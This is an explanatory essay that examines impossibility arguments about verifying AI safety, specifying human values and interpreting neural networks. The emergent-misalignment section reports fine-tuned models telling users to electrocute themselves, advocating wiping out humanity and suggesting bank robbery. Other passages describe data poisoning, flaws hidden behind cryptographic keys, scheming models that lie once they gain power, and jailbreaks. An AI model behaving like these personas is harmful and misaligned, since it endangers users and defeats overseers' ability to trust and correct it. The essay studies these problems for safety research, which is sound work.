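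Yao's theorem on the scarcity of safe policies is a pure state-counting argument. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. If the inputs are strings of m bits and each output is yes or no, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe share for m = 10 is about one in 10^308.

Assuming that only one policy is safe can greatly understate the share of policies that are safe. Suppose 24 of the 1,024 possible inputs are dangerous, and a policy is safe as long as it answers no to those. It can give either answer to each of the other 1,000, so 2^1000 of the 2^1024 possible policies are safe, or about one in 17 million.

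The theorem also assumes that the system could compute every possible policy. Yao defends this on the grounds that networks can memorise any small set of examples, as they did with random labels. But fitting every possible yes-or-no labelling of m inputs takes only 2^m policies, far fewer than the 2^(2^m) needed to compute every yes-or-no function of m bits. Even a network with 28 trillion bits of parameters could compute all such functions only for inputs of up to 44 bits, which is less than three word fragments.

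Addition is at least as rare among possible functions as safety is in this theorem. It too is a single function among an astronomical number, yet networks learn it. Those networks might get a few sums wrong, and the theorem concerns perfect safety, but developers can produce perfect functions too. For example, when Claude's verified version of the zlib compression library compresses and then decompresses any data within its size limit, the result is identical to the original, and only one function returns every input unchanged.

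### Zero volume

Yao also argues geometrically that safe networks have measure zero in the space of possible weights, which has one dimension for each weight in the network. This means they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

The proof defines a network's safety margin as the distance between its inputs and the nearest point where its decision would change. A network counts as safe if its margin is at least some fixed amount. The margin changes continuously with the weights. Yao argues that we can always nudge a safe network's weights in the direction that shrinks the margin until it is too small, so every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it.

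This step is wrong. Suppose the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3. Because the margin changes continuously, a small enough nudge can't take it below 0.1. So every network in some small region around this one is safe, and that region has volume. Only a network with a margin of exactly 0.1 could become unsafe after an arbitrarily small nudge. Yao says a formal check of the main theorems in Lean was in progress, but Lean would not accept this step.

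Yao also drew 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 0.372% of them had less than a 1% chance of causing a hazard. The paper presents this as support for the theorem, but at that rate random guessing would find such a policy about once in every 270 tries.

Even if safe networks had zero volume, training might still find them. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, which has no volume either. In the linear models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the weights that exactly fit every training example take up no volume, and gradient descent converges to them.

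### One failure in a billion

Yao's verification result is sounder. Given a logical formula with m variables, the proof constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether it is is coNP-complete. The results for sorting networks and ReLU networks are similar, yet engineers have verified many of both.

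Yao claims that the same obstacle applies when some failures are acceptable. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and even then, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days. But the proof covers only failure rates below 1/2^m, where m is the input length in bits. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is at most 29, and a computer testing a million inputs a second could try all 2^29 in about nine minutes. The proof does not apply to longer inputs at that failure rate, and testers can estimate the rate from a random sample.

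Yao anticipates the objection that typical cases may be easy, and replies that a capable AI with bad goals would seek out the rare situations in which it could do harm, so good behaviour on average would not be very reassuring. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input. But coNP-completeness concerns the networks that are hardest to check, and an AI doesn't make its own network harder to check by searching for dangerous situations. Someone who wanted to hide a flaw could, however, deliberately build a network that is hard to check, for example by locking the flaw behind a cryptographic key.

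### Rice's theorem

Undecidability would be a more fundamental obstacle, because faster computers can't overcome it. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

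In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program is safe. To find out whether some program X stops, we could write a new program that runs X in isolation and then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when X stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. A similar argument works for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not work for properties of a program's text, such as being longer than 100 lines.

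*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI that is at least as general as a human mind. The paper concludes that no algorithm for certifying the safety of such systems can be free of errors, free of gaps and computationally practical at the same time.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a particular program may still have a proof. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not delete any files. People have also proved much more interesting facts about compilers and an operating-system kernel. Developers choose which program to run, so they can choose one that comes with a proof.

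Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal system. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in such a system and deletes the user's files if it finds a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove this within the system. Gumbau Mezquita also relies on Gödel's theorem, but the theorem gives us no reason to think that useful AI systems resemble this program.

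Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) relies partly on the theorem in *No Certificate for Alignment* but acknowledges that it does not strictly apply to the language models people use. Those models have fixed limits on how much text they can read and on the precision of their arithmetic.

### Machines that always halt

In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI only from machines that always halt. As Gumbau Mezquita describes the proposal, someone could in principle check such a machine exhaustively if it also had finitely many possible inputs.

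Both conditions are necessary. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs X for n steps, and deletes the user's files if X has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it deletes files on some input exactly when X eventually stops, so a general method for checking whether such programs ever delete files would solve the halting problem. If n can't exceed a million, we can check whether the program ever deletes files by trying every value.

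Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking a finite system can still take far too long. Chess, for example, has only about 10^44 positions, but nobody can go through them all. The paper also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that a certificate for one finite system does not cover the other systems it might turn into.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a network of linked computers. Anyone can check a statement like "every computer has a link to another" on one network by going through its computers. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures.

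The proof also uses the halting problem. We can write out a program's complete run as a finite table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. We can also write a logical statement that a table's first row is a correct start, each later row follows from the one above, and the program stops in the last row. Some finite table satisfies this statement if and only if the program stops. Deciding whether the statement is false of every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

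Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware. That is true of an algorithm that has to handle every statement, but a particular statement may have a short proof. For example, a simple induction proves that recursive sorting networks of all sizes sort correctly, even though there are infinitely many sizes.

### A program that rewrites itself

An AI that can rewrite its own code might become unsafe after passing a safety check. Gumbau Mezquita models this with an update rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep the same safety status after the next update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

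Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. Suppose that each update adds 2 to the number a program prints, and that a program is unsafe if it prints 5 or prints nothing. A program that prints 3 is safe now but will be unsafe after one update, so this update rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that starts by printing 0 will then print 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it will never print 5, because 5 is odd.

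A self-modifying AI could work in a similar way if it adopted a new version of itself only after a simple, fixed program had checked a proof that the version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers a scheme like this and objects that the AI would have to give up some safe actions because their proofs are too complex. That is a real drawback, but it comes from the scheme being too cautious.

A bigger problem is that today's AI systems change mainly through training, and a training step does not come with a proof. The theorem also does not cover ordinary training, because it assumes that an update depends only on what a program does. Two networks with different weights can give identical answers, and the same training step can then change those answers differently.

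Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself need to be certified. This is a serious concern if the supervisor has to judge the first AI's behaviour by itself. But a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the AI that writes them.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that certification faces a trilemma, because no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Reluplex is meant to be sound and complete, but it can take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and tractable, but it often fails to reach an answer. A verifier that approves everything is complete and tractable, but it also certifies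 misaligned systems. Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same conclusion as Agarwal with a different argument.

If P does not equal NP, as is generally assumed, the result of Katz and colleagues implies that no method can certify every ReLU network exactly and in polynomial time. Agarwal also offers a second argument, which is supposed to hold even if P equals NP.

Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is above its threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06, so a tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart. However many inputs the tester tries, there will still be gaps between the tested inputs.

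However, a verifier that can read the threshold only has to compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who can't read it can try 0.05 as an input, which gives the right verdict unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general proof also assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. Bound propagation works from the weights, so the proof does not cover it.

Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a network that has two inputs and 32 ReLU units. Bound propagation proved that the output stayed above a limit on regions covering up to 49% of a square, but was inconclusive on regions covering 64% or more. This shows the weakness of one fast method. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could settle the question with a few hundred short calculations. The network also scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen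 below the limit in part of the square. If it did, no sound verifier should certify the whole square.

The trilemma is more useful as a guide to reporting safety results. Agarwal wants developers to state which of the three properties they have given up and what their evidence covers. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure came from an internal set of prompts and guarantees nothing about the model's behavior on other prompts.

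### What behaviour alone cannot exclude

Gumbau Mezquita proves an important limit on testers who see only a system's behaviour. For any finite set of test inputs, a system could behave well on all of them and badly on every other input, and its test results would be identical to those of a system that is always safe. This is Arvan's point made without uncountable sets. The limit holds however much computing power the testers have, unless the system has so few possible inputs that they can try them all.

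Developers therefore need a further assumption to draw conclusions about untested inputs from passed tests. They might assume that the test inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive, or that training rarely produces a function with a hidden condition. There may be good evidence for such an assumption, but it can't come only from passing the same tests again.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, following the philosopher Karl Popper. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Asking a model whether it would lie after gaining power is not a severe test, since an honest model and a scheming one would both answer no. A simulation in which the model appears to have gained power is more severe, but only if the model mistakes it for reality. Searching the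 weights for a mechanism that detects when the model has gained power could be more severe still, because it does not depend on fooling the model.

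## Specifying human values without listing every situation

Testing an AI system's behaviour, or proving anything about it, requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. According to one state-counting argument, nobody can supply this, because every moral rule has exceptions, those exceptions have their own exceptions, and each new yes-or-no detail that could matter doubles the number of situations. Yao's claim that nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour is a version of this argument. The argument assumes that specifying human values means recording a separate verdict for each situation.

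### A billion situations and 31 numbers

Suppose we can describe any situation with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether someone gets hurt, whether the people affected agreed, and whether anyone lied. That gives 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, situations. A person who judged one every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 340 years to judge them all.

But suppose each of the 30 features makes a situation better or worse by a fixed amount. The value of any situation is then a starting score plus the amounts for the features it has, so the rule has only 31 numbers. Someone could work them out from 31 judgments, by scoring the situation with no features and the 30 situations with exactly one, and then use the rule to calculate every other score.

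Fixed weights are too crude for morality because the effect of one feature can depend on another. Cutting someone open is usually terrible, but it can be fine if the person agreed to an operation. The rule can account for this with an extra weight for each pair of features, which is added only when both are present. Cutting might count for −100, consent for 0 and the pair for +110. There are 435 pairs, so the rule now has 466 numbers, and scoring the 435 situations with exactly two features is enough to find the pair weights.

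People can't score situations exactly, but they can often say whether one is acceptable. If ten bits are enough for each number in a rule, the description-length bound used for compressed networks applies here too. About 22,000 randomly chosen situations with correct verdicts are enough to be 95% confident that any 31-number rule that fits them all is wrong on fewer than 1% of situations. The 466-number rule needs about 323,000. These figures depend on the length of the rule and not on the total number of situations, which is a billion here.

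This compression fails if many features interact at once. Adding a number for every group of three features brings the total to 4,526, and adding one for every possible group brings it back to 2^30. Sometimes a short rule exists but becomes long when written as a weighted sum. For example, if situations were good exactly when they had an odd number of features, a weighted sum would need a number for nearly every group.

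It also fails if the list omits a feature that matters. If no feature records whether anyone is conscious, two situations can match on all 30 and still differ greatly in value, and collecting more judgments won't help. Similarly, if two features always occur together in the examples, such as smiling and being happy, the judgments determine only the sum of their weights. A system that optimizes for high scores might then produce smiles without happiness.

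### What Yudkowsky claimed

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device can't process English, so the owner shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother might fall out of a window and break her neck. Each fix adds an entry to what Yudkowsky calls "a giant lookup table" of judgments of every possible path through time.

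Yudkowsky uses this enumeration argument only against listing verdicts by hand, which he compares to programming a chess computer by storing a move for every position. His main claim is about the length of the shortest description of a person's values. He writes that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small" and that no safe wish is shorter than the whole of human morality.

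The number of situations is almost no evidence of how long a description of human values has to be, because values covering a billion situations could take 31 numbers to specify or a billion. Yudkowsky's evidence is a list of things the owner cares about besides the mother's survival, including her health, her state of mind, and what happens to the family dog. The list makes it plausible that human values have many parts, but we can't use it to estimate the length of their description.

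In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that leaving out even one part of human values could ruin everything. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might replay its best experience forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. He claims that more than one part is this essential, but doesn't claim that every part is.

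These examples support that limited claim well, but they are weaker evidence that a typical small error would be disastrous, because Yudkowsky picked omissions with dramatic effects. People's values already differ somewhat, and most of us would presumably find a lot to like in a future that followed a neighbour's values. The danger also depends on how hard a system pursues its goal. A person who doesn't mind repetition may just eat the same lunch every day, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind a system that reshapes the universe.

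### What language models changed

GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what people mean instead of following their words literally, even though nobody gave it a verdict on every situation. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this undercuts an older worry about specifying human values. He was responding to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

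Barnett distinguishes two problems: producing a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI system care about the outcomes that function rates highly. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, but argues that its researchers presented both problems as hard. If developers can soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a reliable answer, the first problem is easier than MIRI suggested.

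The older texts partly support this reading. As Barnett notes, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he said the Disney scene in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room was a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he gave was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

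MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, called writing out people's intentions in full "implausible if not impossible", but it did not conclude that specifying human values was hopeless. It compared the problem to recognising cats, where programmers can't write the rule directly but can build a system that learns one. The agenda also warned that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might not pursue them.

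Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgments. He argues that complexity matters because developers have to get something complicated into a system's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. In 2024 he made the same point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he also observed that the essay's main example isn't an AI.

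The story is consistent with that reply, because a device with no mind can't show what an AI would fail to understand. It also supports Barnett, because the Outcome Pump does exactly what its owner specifies. The disaster comes entirely from a bad specification, not from a lack of caring.

MIRI's researchers do seem to have been surprised by how early AI learned to understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect systems as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 to arrive so early. If language understanding had arrived just before superintelligence, developers would have had little time to use it to specify goals.

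### A short pointer to a long description

A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* restated the dispute in terms of description length. Human values may take many bits to describe, but "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short program. Barnett agreed that this was a reasonable summary of his position. The values are no simpler, but the program can be short because the model already contains a description of them.

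A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that the comparison was unfair, because a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions. Another participant said that a more knowledgeable model makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Developers need the intended goal to become easier to specify relative to other goals.

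Soares thought ethical questions were the wrong test. He said the hard part is to single out goals that remain good when a powerful system pursues them, and that answering everyday dilemmas doesn't show that a model can do this. He also considered singling out such goals the smaller part of the overall problem, and said in a passage Barnett quotes that most of the difficulty lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

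The 30-feature example shows why optimisation makes errors worse. Suppose a model's score for each of the billion situations has an independent random error that follows a bell curve. For a situation chosen at random, the error is usually within about one standard deviation. But a system searching for the highest score will favour situations that the model overrates, and the largest overestimate among a billion is about six standard deviations.

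Squaring the number of situations raises that figure only to about nine, so the number of situations matters much less than the kind of error. If the model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, a search can find those cases, much as attackers find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training.

Vojta Kovařík made a similar point in the comments. He thinks current language models do care about people's preferences, but he sees it as an open question whether much more powerful systems will do so robustly. They would need to have no competing goals, behave well in new circumstances and hold up under heavy optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks without separate input or output filters.

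Another critic said that a superintelligence's goals should include corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), but that a model can't learn it from everyday conduct because it isn't an ordinary human value. Someone replied that the training data still includes what people have written about corrigibility.

Barnett seems right that language models have defeated the argument that specifying human values requires listing every situation. Developers can now get a reasonable verdict from a model on most ordinary situations without listing them. But ordinary questions don't test how well those verdicts would guide a system far more capable than the people who check it, so that is still unknown.

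### Bad code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning experiments, which train a model further on a small set of examples, provide evidence about how models organise what they learn about good conduct. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, a behaviour researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

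In the usual test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, about 50 or more for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48 were misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

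*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car repair. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers then looked inside the models for a cause.

At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can steer the model by adding a fixed pattern, called a direction, to those lists or subtracting it from them while the model runs. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks the lists down into 2.1 million directions. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning, then steered with each one to see whether it changed the model's behavior.

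The most powerful one, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction more simply, by comparing a model's average activity during misaligned answers with its average activity during aligned ones. Removing that direction improved the behaviour of many different misaligned models.

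Later work suggests that these patterns exist before the harmful training. Nadaf took an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model and measured how its activity changed depending on whether it was told the speaker was reckless or cautious. The differences, or persona directions, were similar across four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but blocking a small set of these directions during training reduced this to zero. Blocking randomly chosen directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

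The blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it didn't remove only the broad effect. Nadaf's results come from a single model and don't reproduce the original contrast between ordinary insecure code and the security-course version. The security-course version led to at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

Other studies from 2026 found related patterns in other models:

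- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with single features. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately fine-tuned versions of a small model. Three of the five attention heads (parts that move information between words) most associated with misalignment were in the same places in every version.
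- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a partial repair. Fine-tuning a larger model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

### Why one small change has broad effects

The 30-feature example could include an extra number that multiplies all the weights. It would be 1 when the model plays a helpful character and −1 when it plays a villain. Training on insecure code could reverse only the weight for secure code, or it could reverse the multiplier. If the multiplier is easier to change, all 30 preferences reverse together. Training on the same insecure code written for a security course wouldn't need to change the multiplier, because a helpful teacher might write it.

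This kind of structure lets developers correct a great deal at once. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. The toxic persona direction could also serve as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the usual test found any misaligned answers.

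The same structure lets a small amount of bad data do broad damage. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, though for code the bad share had to reach three quarters. An attacker could exploit this by slipping bad examples into a model's training data. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes misaligned personas as the main problem of this kind that developers have faced in practice. The personas in these experiments are fairly easy to spot because they talk like villains, but a more discreet one could be much harder to notice.

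Real models reverse less neatly than the multiplier suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 training sets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in very different ways. A single direction may therefore control much of the effect without describing all of it, and researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

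These experiments also don't show that human values have a short description. The multiplier is a small change only because the model already has weights learned from an enormous amount of text.

### Preferences and mistakes

Learning values from human behaviour has another limit, which would remain even with only two possible choices. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations of behaviour isn't enough to separate what people want from how badly they pursue it.

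Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may prefer tea and choose accordingly. They may prefer coffee but always choose the drink they like less. Or they may have no preference and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations fit, and watching the person choose tea again, however many times, won't rule any of them out.

We would normally dismiss the odd explanations as contrived, as we do with grue emeralds. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't justify doing so here. They describe a person as a set of preferences and a planner that turns those preferences into choices. Suppose the 466-number rule, with a planner that picks the highest-scoring option, predicts everything a person does. If we reverse the sign of all 466 numbers and have the planner pick the lowest-scoring option, the predictions are identical and the description is hardly any longer.

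The habit explanation does just as well. It gives the person no preferences and uses a planner that contains a description of their behaviour. Every explanation that predicts the behaviour has to contain that information in some form, so none can be much shorter than this one. The true explanation may well be longer, because it also has to identify which choices were mistakes.

The proof allows that values can be learned, but it shows that the learner needs some further assumption, for example that people usually choose what they prefer, or that they are generally sincere when they say they regret something. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and a language model can learn from text in which people explain what they wanted and where they went wrong. But writing is also behaviour, so treating those explanations as honest is another such assumption.

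Developers of recommendation systems already face a version of this problem. If someone watches videos until three in the morning, the system records the same behavior whether they were enjoying themselves or wished they could stop. The developers have to decide what counts as evidence that watching was a mistake, such as what the person says the next day.

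## Interpreting networks with billions of parameters

AI developers can read every weight in a model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from those weights, and from the activity they produce, which algorithm the network carries out. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for some behaviour. According to one state-counting argument, this search is hopeless in a large model. Each connection can be inside or outside a circuit, so a network with E connections has 2^E possible subcircuits. A network with 1,000 connections has about 10^301, and leading models have many billions of parameters.

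Critics of interpretability rarely rely on that number alone. Some argue that circuits take too much work to find. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, claim that "an intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness remains" even if researchers overcome every practical obstacle. Others argue that the explanation would be too long. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, warn that tracing circuits in the usual way can yield "intractably large circuits", though they propose a tool to avoid this. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. The two objections need separate answers because the length of an explanation doesn't determine how hard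 it is to find.

### The smallest circuit

A circuit here is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input when all the other neurons are switched off. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that deciding whether a network has such a circuit within a given size limit is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a stronger hardness result for a related kind of circuit.

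These theorems are much better evidence than the figure of 2^E, but they have the usual limits of worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues studied multi-layer perceptrons, or plain layered networks. Transformers contain such layers, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also say that the earlier result by Adolfi and van Rooij concerned abstract biological networks and cannot inform the search for circuits in artificial ones.

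The search becomes manageable if we relax the goal slightly and look for any circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, rather than the smallest circuit. To find one, we can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 sets of neurons, but this method takes at most 1,000 runs. However, the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful.

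Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which tries removing a network's parts one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output. The method often finds something informative, but its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and can fail on inputs the researchers did not try. Newer methods don't search through subcircuits. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues optimise the choice of connections, much as training optimises weights.

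### Finding the largest of four numbers

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about what it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The researchers could test all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they knew the models' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and could compare it with the accuracy a shorter proof would guarantee.

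Each model has a single attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each of the four numbers and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 20, 53, 12, 50, the 53 gets about 41 times the weight of the 50, or about 98% of the total. The head then copies the result to the output, so the model's answer is 53. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 inputs. The order of the numbers has little effect on the answer, as does a separate path that carries the last number straight to the output.

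A brute-force proof runs the model on every input, without using any of this. It takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and guarantees the full 99.92%.

The second proof relies on the head blending its inputs. Suppose the input is 10, 63, 40, 25. The model goes wrong only if the other numbers together push some wrong answer above 63. Their effects add up, so the 10 and the 40 together can't raise a wrong answer more than two copies of whichever raises it more. If we set aside the small effect of order, a model that answers 63 for both 10, 63, 10, 25 and 40, 63, 40, 25 must also answer 63 for the original input. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. It assumes the worst case for order, which leaves about 179,000 such inputs. By also reusing intermediate results, Gross and colleagues reduced the work to about 2^25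 operations, four million times fewer than brute force. They call this proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so a proof can group them together and assume the worst case for them. It then only has to check pairs of numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
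|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column shows how many numbers the proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the model as a table of 2^30 entries, with 64 scores for each of 2^24 inputs.

The model is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the guarantee weakens. As with bound propagation, some of the loss comes from assuming the worst about each part separately, even when those worst cases can't occur together. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

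### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In their explanation, attention depends on a number's size. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the attention scores, but the rest isn't zero. The scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the finished product introduces only a small error. Simplifying each table first takes less computation, but then we have to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

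Suppose a model's answer depends on 100 small leftover effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. A model whose right answer leads by 0.5 will almost never make a mistake, but a worst-case proof can't rule one out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors mostly cancel out. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, as ARC, which funded the work, is trying to do for rare outputs.

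Compact proofs have been useful on other small networks, partly because a failed proof can expose a wrong explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that two research groups had published conflicting explanations of how networks learn a family of operations from algebra. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a fuller explanation and uses compact proofs to confirm it for a large fraction of the networks tested. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out to work differently.

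Another approach is to build circuits that are easy to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes small circuits for which a solver can either confirm that a short symbolic explanation is exactly right or return a counterexample. The work does not attempt to verify whole language models.

### More concepts than neurons

In large models, researchers first have to decide which parts to explain. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

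The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts are arrows in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, the network measures how far the current activity points along that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, the result is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU unit turns the negative values into zero. This works perfectly as long as only one concept is present, but neither neuron has a meaning of its own.

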